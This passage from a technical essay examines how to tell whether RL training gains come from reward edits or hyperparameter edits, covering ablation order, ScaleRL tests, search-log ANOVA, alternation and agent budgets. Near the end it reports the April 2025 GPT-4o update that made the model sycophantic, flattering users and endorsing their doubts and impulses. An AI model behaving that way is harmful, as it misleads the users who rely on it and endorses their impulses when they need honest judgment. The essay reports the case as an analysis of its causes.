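Unlike reversion losses, these increments always add up to the total gain, here 20 points. The +3 is the penalty's effect when it is added after two of the other changes and before the last two. Its effect would probably be different elsewhere in the order, so the +3 can't simply be read as the reward's share of the gain.

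The penalty grows linearly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1. If all 16 answers to a question are correct and some are overlong, only the penalty makes their rewards differ, and GRPO uses that difference to train the model to answer more briefly. The last change in the table discards these questions, so it removes some of the penalty's influence.

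Averaging over tokens probably does the opposite, giving a penalty on long answers more effect. If one answer has 2,000 tokens and another has 18,000, averaging by answer gives each half of the weight, while averaging by token gives the long one 90%. The other four changes can be on or off in 16 combinations. The penalty could have a different effect in each, and the table covers only one.

The order may not be strictly cumulative. The *Recipe* (2025) for verl, the training software used in the experiment, explains that most of the paper's runs, including the best one, left out the first change because it overlaps with the penalty. So at some point as the score rose from 36% to 50%, the first change was removed while others were added. If it was removed in the penalty's row, the +3 there reflects both edits. In that case, if the first change was still worth 6 points, the penalty must have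 added 9.

The same page lists new runs of the last three rows, with accuracies of 44%, 50% and 52%, compared with 41%, 42% and 50% in the paper. Token averaging added 6 points in the new runs instead of 1, and the sampling change added 2 instead of 8. The changes were added in the same order both times, so order can't explain the difference. Seed noise could, and so could the setup, since the 44% run used different processors and an older software image. Yu and colleagues repeated the test 32 times for each model, but that does not measure the variation between training runs. verl strongly recommends modifying only one thing at a time. This is good advice for finding a fault, but the gain measured for each change could still depend on the order in which the changes are added.

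### Leave-one-out tests at large scale

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested changes in both directions. They first tried changes on a baseline, then combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL, and finally trained seven variants of that recipe with one component changed in each. Every variant took 16,000 GPU-hours. The task metric was the pass rate on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, and they fitted a curve to it:

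$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here C is the computing time so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. The other two numbers describe how quickly the curve approaches A. Three runs of the unchanged recipe gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015, so the researchers treated differences within 0.02 as noise.

By that standard, none of the seven components affected the ceiling. One of them was the use of 32-bit precision in the network's last layer, which reduces the mismatch between the probabilities that the generation and training programs compute for the same token. Adding it to the baseline had raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, but removing it from the finished recipe made little difference.

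The precision fix would be worth 9 points in a build-up table and almost none in a reversion test, and both results can be right. Khatri and colleagues report that the fix helps most with losses like those in GRPO and DAPO, whereas ScaleRL uses CISPO. If the mismatch does little harm with CISPO, the two changes are partly redundant, and reverting both together should lower the ceiling. The early runs were also much shorter, mostly around 4,000 GPU-hours, so their ceilings rely more on extrapolation. The researchers kept the fix, and on a larger model the recipe performed worse without it.

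The variants differed more in speed. To compare them, the researchers gave all the curves the same ceiling and refitted B, which is higher when training is more efficient. B was 2.01 for the full recipe and 1.77 with DAPO's loss. However, fixing the ceiling makes any real difference in ceilings look like a difference in efficiency. The margin of 0.02 can also hide small effects that add up. Seven components worth 0.01 each would all be judged irrelevant, but removing all of them could add up to a loss of 0.07.

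Only one variant changed the reward. ScaleRL normally stops long answers by inserting a phrase that prompts the model to finish. The variant removed these interruptions and instead subtracted a penalty from the reward for correct answers longer than 12,000 tokens, which did not improve performance. Because the baseline had also used interruptions, the variant replaced them with something new rather than reverting to the baseline. It changed both the reward and how the model generates answers, so the result supports keeping interruptions but doesn't isolate the effect of the length penalty.

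### What the search log can add

Analysing the configurations and scores logged during a search requires no new training. The usual tool is functional ANOVA. As *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) describes it, the analyst fits a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to the logged scores. The method then divides the variance of the forest's predictions among the settings and their interactions.

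*PED-ANOVA* (2023) gives the calculation for a single setting's importance, which is the variance of the setting's average scores divided by the total variance. Each average is the mean score at one value of the setting, over all values of the others. In World C, the averages are 59 for the old reward and 65 for the new one, with a variance of 9. The total variance of the four scores is 59.5, so the reward's importance is 15%. The hyperparameters account for 34% and the interaction for 51%.

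These percentages have no sign. Swapping the labels "old" and "new" would leave them unchanged, so they can't show whether an edit helped. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) makes a similar criticism of importance scores in general, and adds that functional ANOVA needs a large, representative sample of configurations.

Search logs are seldom representative of the whole search space. Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots* that Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next configuration, concentrates on promising regions and so can bias plots drawn from its logs. They propose dividing the space into regions and relying on the plots only where the model fitted to the log is more certain. An agent that builds each edit on its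 best configuration so far has the same problem.

Suppose a log from World C contains equal numbers of runs scoring 60 (neither edit), 55 (the reward edit alone) and 75 (both). A decision tree splits first on the hyperparameters, because that separates the 75s from the rest. The log contains the new hyperparameters only with the new reward, so the tree also predicts 75 for the new hyperparameters with the old reward, where the true score is 58. Functional ANOVA on these predictions assigns 96% of the variance to the hyperparameters and 2% to the interaction, whereas the true scores give 34% and 51%.

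Luck also distorts adaptive logs. Suppose two settings have the same true mean of 60, with the usual 5-point seed noise. An agent tries each once, then gives nine more runs to whichever scored higher. On average, the logged mean will be about 60.3 for the favoured setting and 57.2 for the other, because the extra runs dilute the favoured setting's lucky first score, while the other setting is never rerun.

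Failed runs can also distort the analysis. In *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019), a few combinations with very high errors dominated the variance and made every individual hyperparameter look unimportant. Restricting the analysis to the best configurations gave a better picture of the region with reasonable performance. But selecting runs by score can remove the comparisons needed to separate the edits. In World C, discarding every run below 59 leaves only the original two, at 60 and 75, which differ by both edits.

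A log is therefore more useful for deciding which edits to revert first than for the attribution itself. Adding some randomly chosen configurations makes it more informative. For comparison with their agent, Jain and Linares ran 24 random configurations on the docking task. All the runs with the safety filter off entered the forbidden zone, and none of the runs with it on did. Because the filter setting was chosen at random, this is good evidence that the filter caused the difference. Reverting the agent's edits would not have shown this, because the agent had left the filter on throughout and so there was no edit to undo. However, none of the 24 runs learned to dock, so they provide little evidence about which settings make docking accurate.

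## What attribution costs in runs and time

Every run used to explain an improvement is one the engineer can't use to look for a better configuration. How much this slows the search depends on the budget, the number of machines and how strongly the reward and the hyperparameters interact.

### Four ways to spend 24 runs

Suppose an engineer can do 24 training runs, one per configuration, and already has a score for the baseline. Each idea combines one reward edit with one hyperparameter edit.

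| Policy | Pairs tried | What the scores can identify | What the policy misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double edits | 24 | The combined effect of each pair | Which edit caused a gain, and good edits cancelled out by bad partners |
| Alternation | 12 | One simple effect of each edit | Interactions, and pairs that help only together |
| Two-by-two test of each pair | 8 | Both simple effects of each edit, and the interaction | The 16 pairs there was no budget to try |
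| 20 runs of free search, then a 4-run audit | Up to 20 | How much of the final gain depends on the reward edits and how much on the hyperparameter edits | The reasons for everything the search discarded |

If one pair in ten raises the score by 15 points and the rest do nothing, the chance of trying at least one good pair is 92% with double edits (1 − 0.9²⁴), 88% with free search, 72% with alternation and 57% with two-by-two tests. The 72% overstates alternation's chance of finding a gain unless one of the two edits produces the gain by itself. If the good pairs resemble World C, alternation tries both edits and discards both, unless a run scores high by chance.

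Even if a search tries a good pair, seed noise can keep that pair from getting the highest score. With the usual 5-point seed noise and 23 other pairs that have no effect, a pair that adds 15 points gets the highest of the 24 scores about 83% of the time, but one that adds 5 points does so only about 20% of the time.

The two-by-two tests are noisy too. With one run per configuration, a main effect has a standard error of 5 points and an interaction has one of 10. The tests would probably detect World C's interaction of 22 points, but they could easily miss the reward edit's main effect of 6 points. The design identifies every effect, but 24 runs spread over eight pairs are too few to measure any of them well.

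The four runs in the last row's audit allow one two-by-two experiment on the accumulated reward and hyperparameter edits, again with a standard error of 5 points on each main effect. That is precise enough to confirm that a 20-point gain came mostly from the reward, but not to show how much of a 6-point gain came from each set of edits.

Another use of the four runs is to test the missing configurations only for pairs that win. If one pair in ten wins, 20 double edits produce two winners on average, and each needs two more runs to complete its two-by-two table. This explains successes with the fewest runs, but it doesn't separate the two effects in pairs that fail, so a reward edit that adds 15 points goes unnoticed if its partner subtracts 15.

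### Waiting time and parallel machines

If each run takes six hours, all four policies use 144 machine-hours, or six days on a single machine. With three machines, the engineer can train the three new configurations of a two-by-two test together and finish eight pairs in 48 hours. Double edits also take 48 hours if the engineer tests them three at a time, although pairs tested at the same time can't build on each other's results. Strict alternation still takes 144 hours, because each edit starts from the outcome of the last one. The other two machines are idle unless they run extra seeds, which improves the estimates but triples the compute.

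An engineer can speed up alternation by training each edit alone and both together at the same time, instead of waiting to see whether the reward edit is worth keeping. Those three runs and the baseline make up a full two-by-two test, which includes the score that alternation would have left out. Twelve pairs then take 72 hours instead of 144, but require 36 runs instead of 24. This factorial design is therefore hard to beat when there are spare machines and deadlines are urgent. When compute is the limit, running in parallel doesn't help, because it doesn't reduce the total compute needed.

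### The slowdown of alternation near an optimum

Alternation can also be slow when it works. Near the best configuration, the score usually falls away roughly as a quadratic. Let x be the distance of one reward weight from its best value and y the distance of one hyperparameter from its best value. The score lost is then

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12\left(ax^2+2cxy+by^2\right)$$

The curvatures a and b measure how sharply the score falls when only one setting is wrong, and c measures how much the best value of each setting depends on the other. The score has a single best point if a and b are positive and ab is greater than c².

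With the hyperparameter fixed at y, the best reward weight is where the derivative ax + cy is zero. With the reward weight then fixed, the best hyperparameter is where cx + by is zero. Putting the two steps together gives

$$x=-\frac{c}{a}\,y \qquad\qquad y_{\text{new}}=-\frac{c}{b}\,x=\frac{c^2}{ab}\,y$$

Each full cycle therefore multiplies a hyperparameter's distance from its best value by c²/(ab). With a = b = 1 and c = 0.9, the ratio is 0.81, so a hyperparameter that starts 10 units from its best value is 8.1 units away after one cycle, 6.6 after two and 5.3 after three. With c = 0.3, the ratio is 0.09, and it is 0.9 units away after one cycle.

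The lost score depends on the square of the distance, so after the first step it shrinks by the square of the ratio each cycle.

| c²/(ab) | Cycles to cut the distance a hundredfold | Cycles to cut the lost score a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.81 | 22 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 230 |

Real tuning is slower than this. The formula assumes that each step finds the exact best value for its side, which would itself take several runs, and that there is no noise. Suppose the configuration is 4 points below the best achievable score and the ratio is 0.81. The next full cycle gains about 1.4 points. To measure that gain with a standard error of half its size, the engineer would need roughly 100 seeds for each configuration. Most engineers would conclude that tuning had converged when in fact it had only become too slow to see. (With several settings on each side, a, b and c become matrices,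 and the slowest combination of settings determines the long-run rate.)

Ratios close to 1 arise when two settings nearly compensate for each other, as reward scale and the entropy coefficient do. Good configurations then lie along a narrow ridge, and alternating between the settings zigzags across it in small steps. Changing both settings together can follow the ridge instead. If every change of x comes with a change of −(c/b)x in the hyperparameter, the cross term vanishes and one cycle is enough. For reward scale and the entropy coefficient, this means doubling both at once and treating the two changes as a single edit.

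### When alternation is a good way to search

Alternating between reward changes and hyperparameter changes is slower, but there are good reasons to do it even if attribution doesn't matter. Each step searches a smaller space, and if a run collapses, the engineer knows whether to inspect the reward or the hyperparameters.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient End-to-End AutoML via Scalable Search Space Decomposition*, tested the first of these advantages outside RL. Their system, VolcanoML, builds prediction models for tables of data. It chooses a learning algorithm, the algorithm's hyperparameters and how to transform the raw data (feature engineering). VolcanoML can search everything jointly, search separately for each algorithm, or alternate between two groups of settings, holding one group at its best values so far while it searches the other. When it alternates, after a few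 rounds it gives the next trial to whichever group has brought the larger average improvement.

The researchers compared several search plans and two older systems. These are the average ranks of four of the plans among the seven competitors, where lower is better:

| Plan | Classification (20 datasets) | Regression (10 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Search everything jointly | 4.30 | 4.95 |
| Alternate between features and everything else | 4.80 | 3.40 |
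| Search separately for each algorithm | 2.98 | 3.00 |
| Search separately for each algorithm, alternating between features and hyperparameters | 2.58 | 2.20 |

Alternation alone did worse than joint search on classification and better on regression. It did best within a single algorithm. Li and colleagues had observed that the best features differ between algorithms, but that for a given algorithm, a better set of features usually stays better when the hyperparameters change. In the notation above, c is large across algorithms and small within one. They warn that alternation may never reach the optimum when the two groups depend strongly on each other. The ranks exaggerate the differences, since all the plans finished within one percentage point of each other on most classification datasets.

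Li and colleagues ran a comparison relevant to the habit of settling the reward first and never returning to it. In one version, they chose the algorithm with everything else at default values, then the features, then the hyperparameters, fixing each choice before moving on. Their original plan, which keeps returning to earlier choices, did better on eight of ten datasets and tied on one.

None of these experiments had a reward to edit. The nearest evidence from RL is the study described earlier, which tuned SAC's rewards and hyperparameters jointly. Its results favour joint search, but it did not test alternation.

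### One factor at a time against fractional factorials

Engineers in other fields have argued for a century about whether to change one factor at a time. Textbooks on experimental design mostly treat it as a beginner's mistake. In an MIT lecture, *Experimentation and Robust Design of Engineering Systems*, Frey (2008) defends an adaptive version, in which the engineer starts from some configuration, changes each factor once, and keeps each change only if the result improves. With n factors, this takes n + 1 runs.

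Frey and two colleagues replayed this procedure on 66 sets of results from published full factorial experiments, in which every combination had a known outcome. They compared it with fractional factorials. The table gives the percentage of the possible improvement that each method achieved, with the adaptive method first. Experimental error is measured relative to the combined effects of the factors.

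| Interactions | No error | Error of 0.5 | Error of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 / 99 | 89 / 92 | 69 / 75 |
| Moderate | 96 / 90 | 83 / 84 | 64 / 70 |
| Strong | 86 / 67 | 72 / 64 | 56 / 50 |
| Dominant | 80 / 39 | 70 / 35 | 59 / 35 |

As a rule of thumb, the adaptive method did better than the fractional factorial when error was below a quarter of the combined effects or interactions were above a quarter. The adaptive method can't measure interactions, but it does better when they are strong because it tests each change alongside the best settings found so far and keeps the changes that suit those settings. The fractional factorial picks settings by their main effects, which are averages over many configurations. When interactions are strong, those averages can differ from the effects in the configuration actually used.

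With Hungjen Wang, Frey also worked out how often this happens in a simple model. Main effects, two-way interactions and noise are all random, with standard deviations σ_ME, σ_INT and σ_ε. The probability that the method sets the first factor in the direction of its main effect is

$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\frac{\sigma_{ME}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{ME}^2+(n-1)\,\sigma_{INT}^2+\tfrac12\sigma_\varepsilon^2}}$$

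With two factors, no noise and interactions half as large as main effects, the method chooses the setting that is better on average in 85% of cases. With nine factors, this falls to 70%. In the other 30% of cases, the chosen setting is worse on average but better in combination with the current settings of the other eight factors. That is fine for a search, but for attribution, an engineer who reads "kept" as "helpful in general" will be wrong about nearly one such factor in three.

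The comparison was with fractional factorials, so it does not count against a full two-by-two test of one reward edit and one hyperparameter edit. Without noise, alternation finds the best of the three configurations it trains, while the two-by-two test finds the best of all four. If every ranking of the four scores were equally likely, alternation would find the best configuration three times out of four. Its chances are lower near a well-tuned baseline, where few changes help on their own.

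### Earning and learning

Statisticians study a related conflict in multi-armed bandits, problems in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. Regret is the total payoff lost by not always choosing the best option. Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, treat low regret and accurate estimates of the differences between options as competing goals. They characterise the policies that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on the other.

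A calculation with two options shows where the conflict comes from. Let Δ be the true gap between them and m the number of times the worse one is tried. The regret is R = mΔ. Even if the better option's average were known perfectly, the estimated gap would have a standard error of at least σ/√m. Substituting m = R/Δ gives

$$\text{standard error}\times\sqrt{R}\;\ge\;\sigma\sqrt{\Delta}$$

For a given gap, halving the smallest possible error requires four times the regret. With a gap of 4 points, 5-point noise and 100 trials, trying the worse option only four times results in 16 points of regret and a standard error of about 2.6 points. Splitting the trials equally reduces the standard error to 1 point but raises the regret to 200 points.

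This calculation assumes independent noise, a constant gap and a real loss every time someone uses the worse option. The last assumption fits a clinical trial, where the loss falls on patients, but not most tuning. A training run that scores 55 uses as much compute as one that scores 75, and nobody has to use the resulting policy, so only the final configuration matters. With two configurations and equal noise, splitting the runs equally gives both the best estimate of the gap and the best chance of choosing the better configuration, so the two goals don't conflict.

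In tuning, the engineer has to choose which configurations to run. Filling in the two missing cells of a two-by-two table of rewards and hyperparameters takes two runs that could have tested two new pairs. Regret matters if the engineer tests configurations on a working robot or on the public, because people then experience every bad version.

*Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (Xie, Cao and Xu, 2026) extends the analysis to choices of several options at once. It distinguishes full-bandit feedback, a single result for the whole combination, from semi-bandit feedback, a separate result for each part. A training run that changes both the reward and a hyperparameter gives full-bandit feedback. Logging each reward term separately doesn't change that, because the log records how much of each term the agent earned, not how much each edit contributed to the task metric.

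### How agents spent their budgets in 2026

Agents that run their own experiments have mostly spent their budgets on search. Fang and colleagues' LLMZero system trained a language model on four tasks, with up to 16 phases per task. Each phase either started afresh or resumed from an earlier checkpoint with new settings. Each task took between 4,159 and 10,013 GPU-hours. Calls to the language model that chose the settings cost $48 across all four tasks, so almost all of the expense was training.

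The published configurations of the four winning sequences contain 13 transitions between phases. By a count of the listed settings, each transition changed three to seven settings, with an average of about five. Fang and colleagues consider this a strength, since the settings often need to change together, and 11 of the 13 transitions raised the validation score. Removing the ability to chain phases lowered accuracy on a music-theory task from 82.2% to 72.8%. This drop supports the sequence as a whole but is little evidence about any one setting.

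The music-theory task shows how much run time it would take to learn which changes affected the score. In the second phase, the agent tightened several settings at once, and the validation score fell from 70.0% to 67.2%. In the third phase, it loosened several together, and the score rose to 83.0%. The agent gave a separate reason for each change, but the third phase also lasted 100 training steps, compared with 20 for the second, so longer training could account for some of the gain. The agent's diagnosis that the score had been flat since step 25 is evidence against this, though a plateau of a few steps is weak evidence.

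The run containing the third phase took 846 GPU-hours. Extending the second phase unchanged for the same length would have tested the training-length explanation using about a fifth of the GPU-hours of the whole search. Fang and colleagues count five loosened settings. Restoring them one at a time, with one run each, would have taken about 4,230 GPU-hours, slightly more than the entire search for that task.

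The reward functions stayed fixed in these experiments, so LLMZero is not a direct example of changing rewards and hyperparameters together. However, one of the five loosened settings was the coefficient of a KL penalty in the reward. A system that edits only "hyperparameters" can therefore change the training reward, and an engineer who wants to separate reward effects from hyperparameter effects has to check where each coefficient enters the code.

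LLMZero saves compute by stopping some runs early, which makes later attribution harder. A second language model monitors each run and stops it if it seems unlikely to beat the best score so far. It stopped 62.1% of runs, which Fang and colleagues estimate cut GPU use by 40–60%. This is sensible for search, but a run that stopped at step 36 can't be compared fairly with one that reached step 180, so early stopping leaves fewer usable comparisons in the log.

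*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* examined how agents use such budgets on nine tabular prediction tasks. One agent, AIDE, makes a single small change each time it improves a working program, which is much closer to one edit per iteration. Yet 46% of the bugs it hit had already occurred in another branch of its search. A shared list of known errors and fixes reduced this to 7.8%, and the share of programs that ran without error rose from 54.7% to 79.0%. The agents also tended to stop after a few working solutions, with time left to tune hyperparameters.

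If those rates applied to a budget of 24 runs, the number that produced a score would rise from 13 to 19. The six extra scored runs would more than cover a four-run audit. This comparison overstates the saving, because the rates come from two-hour searches on ordinary processors, and a program that crashes at once wastes far less than a full RL run. Even so, it is a reason to look for wasted runs before deciding that attribution would take too many runs.

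### When the cause is worth knowing

Attributing an effect to the reward or the hyperparameters is worth the extra runs and time when the answer could change a later decision. Someone who will use the final configuration only on the robot it was tuned for can usually skip attribution, because useless edits do little harm beyond making the configuration longer.

Suppose an engineer wants to reuse the new reward on three other robots and thinks there is a 30% chance that it contributed nothing. If a useless reward would waste ten runs on each robot, knowing beforehand whether it contributed would save 0.3 × 3 × 10 = 9 runs on average. That justifies a four-run audit if the audit is reliable. With one run per configuration it often won't be, so the real saving is smaller, and the engineer may do better to spend all nine runs on a more careful test. The test also has to match the planned use,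 so if the other robots will keep their old hyperparameters, it should estimate Y10 − Y00.

Attribution is most valuable when a configuration does something harmful that the task metric did not measure. Developers can stop the harm without knowing its cause by going back to the previous version, but the cause matters if they want to keep the other improvements.

OpenAI faced this choice in spring 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped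 the model towards sycophancy. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

In this case, changes that looked good separately may have done harm together, which is the reverse of World C, and all of them would have passed if tested one at a time. They were not hyperparameter edits, so the case is not evidence of how often rewards and hyperparameters interact.

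A common shortcut for finding a faulty edit would also work poorly when edits interact. If one edit out of 16 causes a problem by itself, an engineer can revert half of them, see whether the problem goes away, and keep halving the list of candidates until one is left, which takes four runs. But if the problem requires two edits together, reverting either one removes it. The search then blames only one edit and rules out the other, which may cause the same problem later in combination with different edits.

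More runs would not have been enough for OpenAI either, because none of the evaluations used to approve the release measured sycophancy. Offline evaluations and tests with a small number of users looked good, though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. A full factorial experiment scored on the same evaluations would have shown that the changes worked well together.
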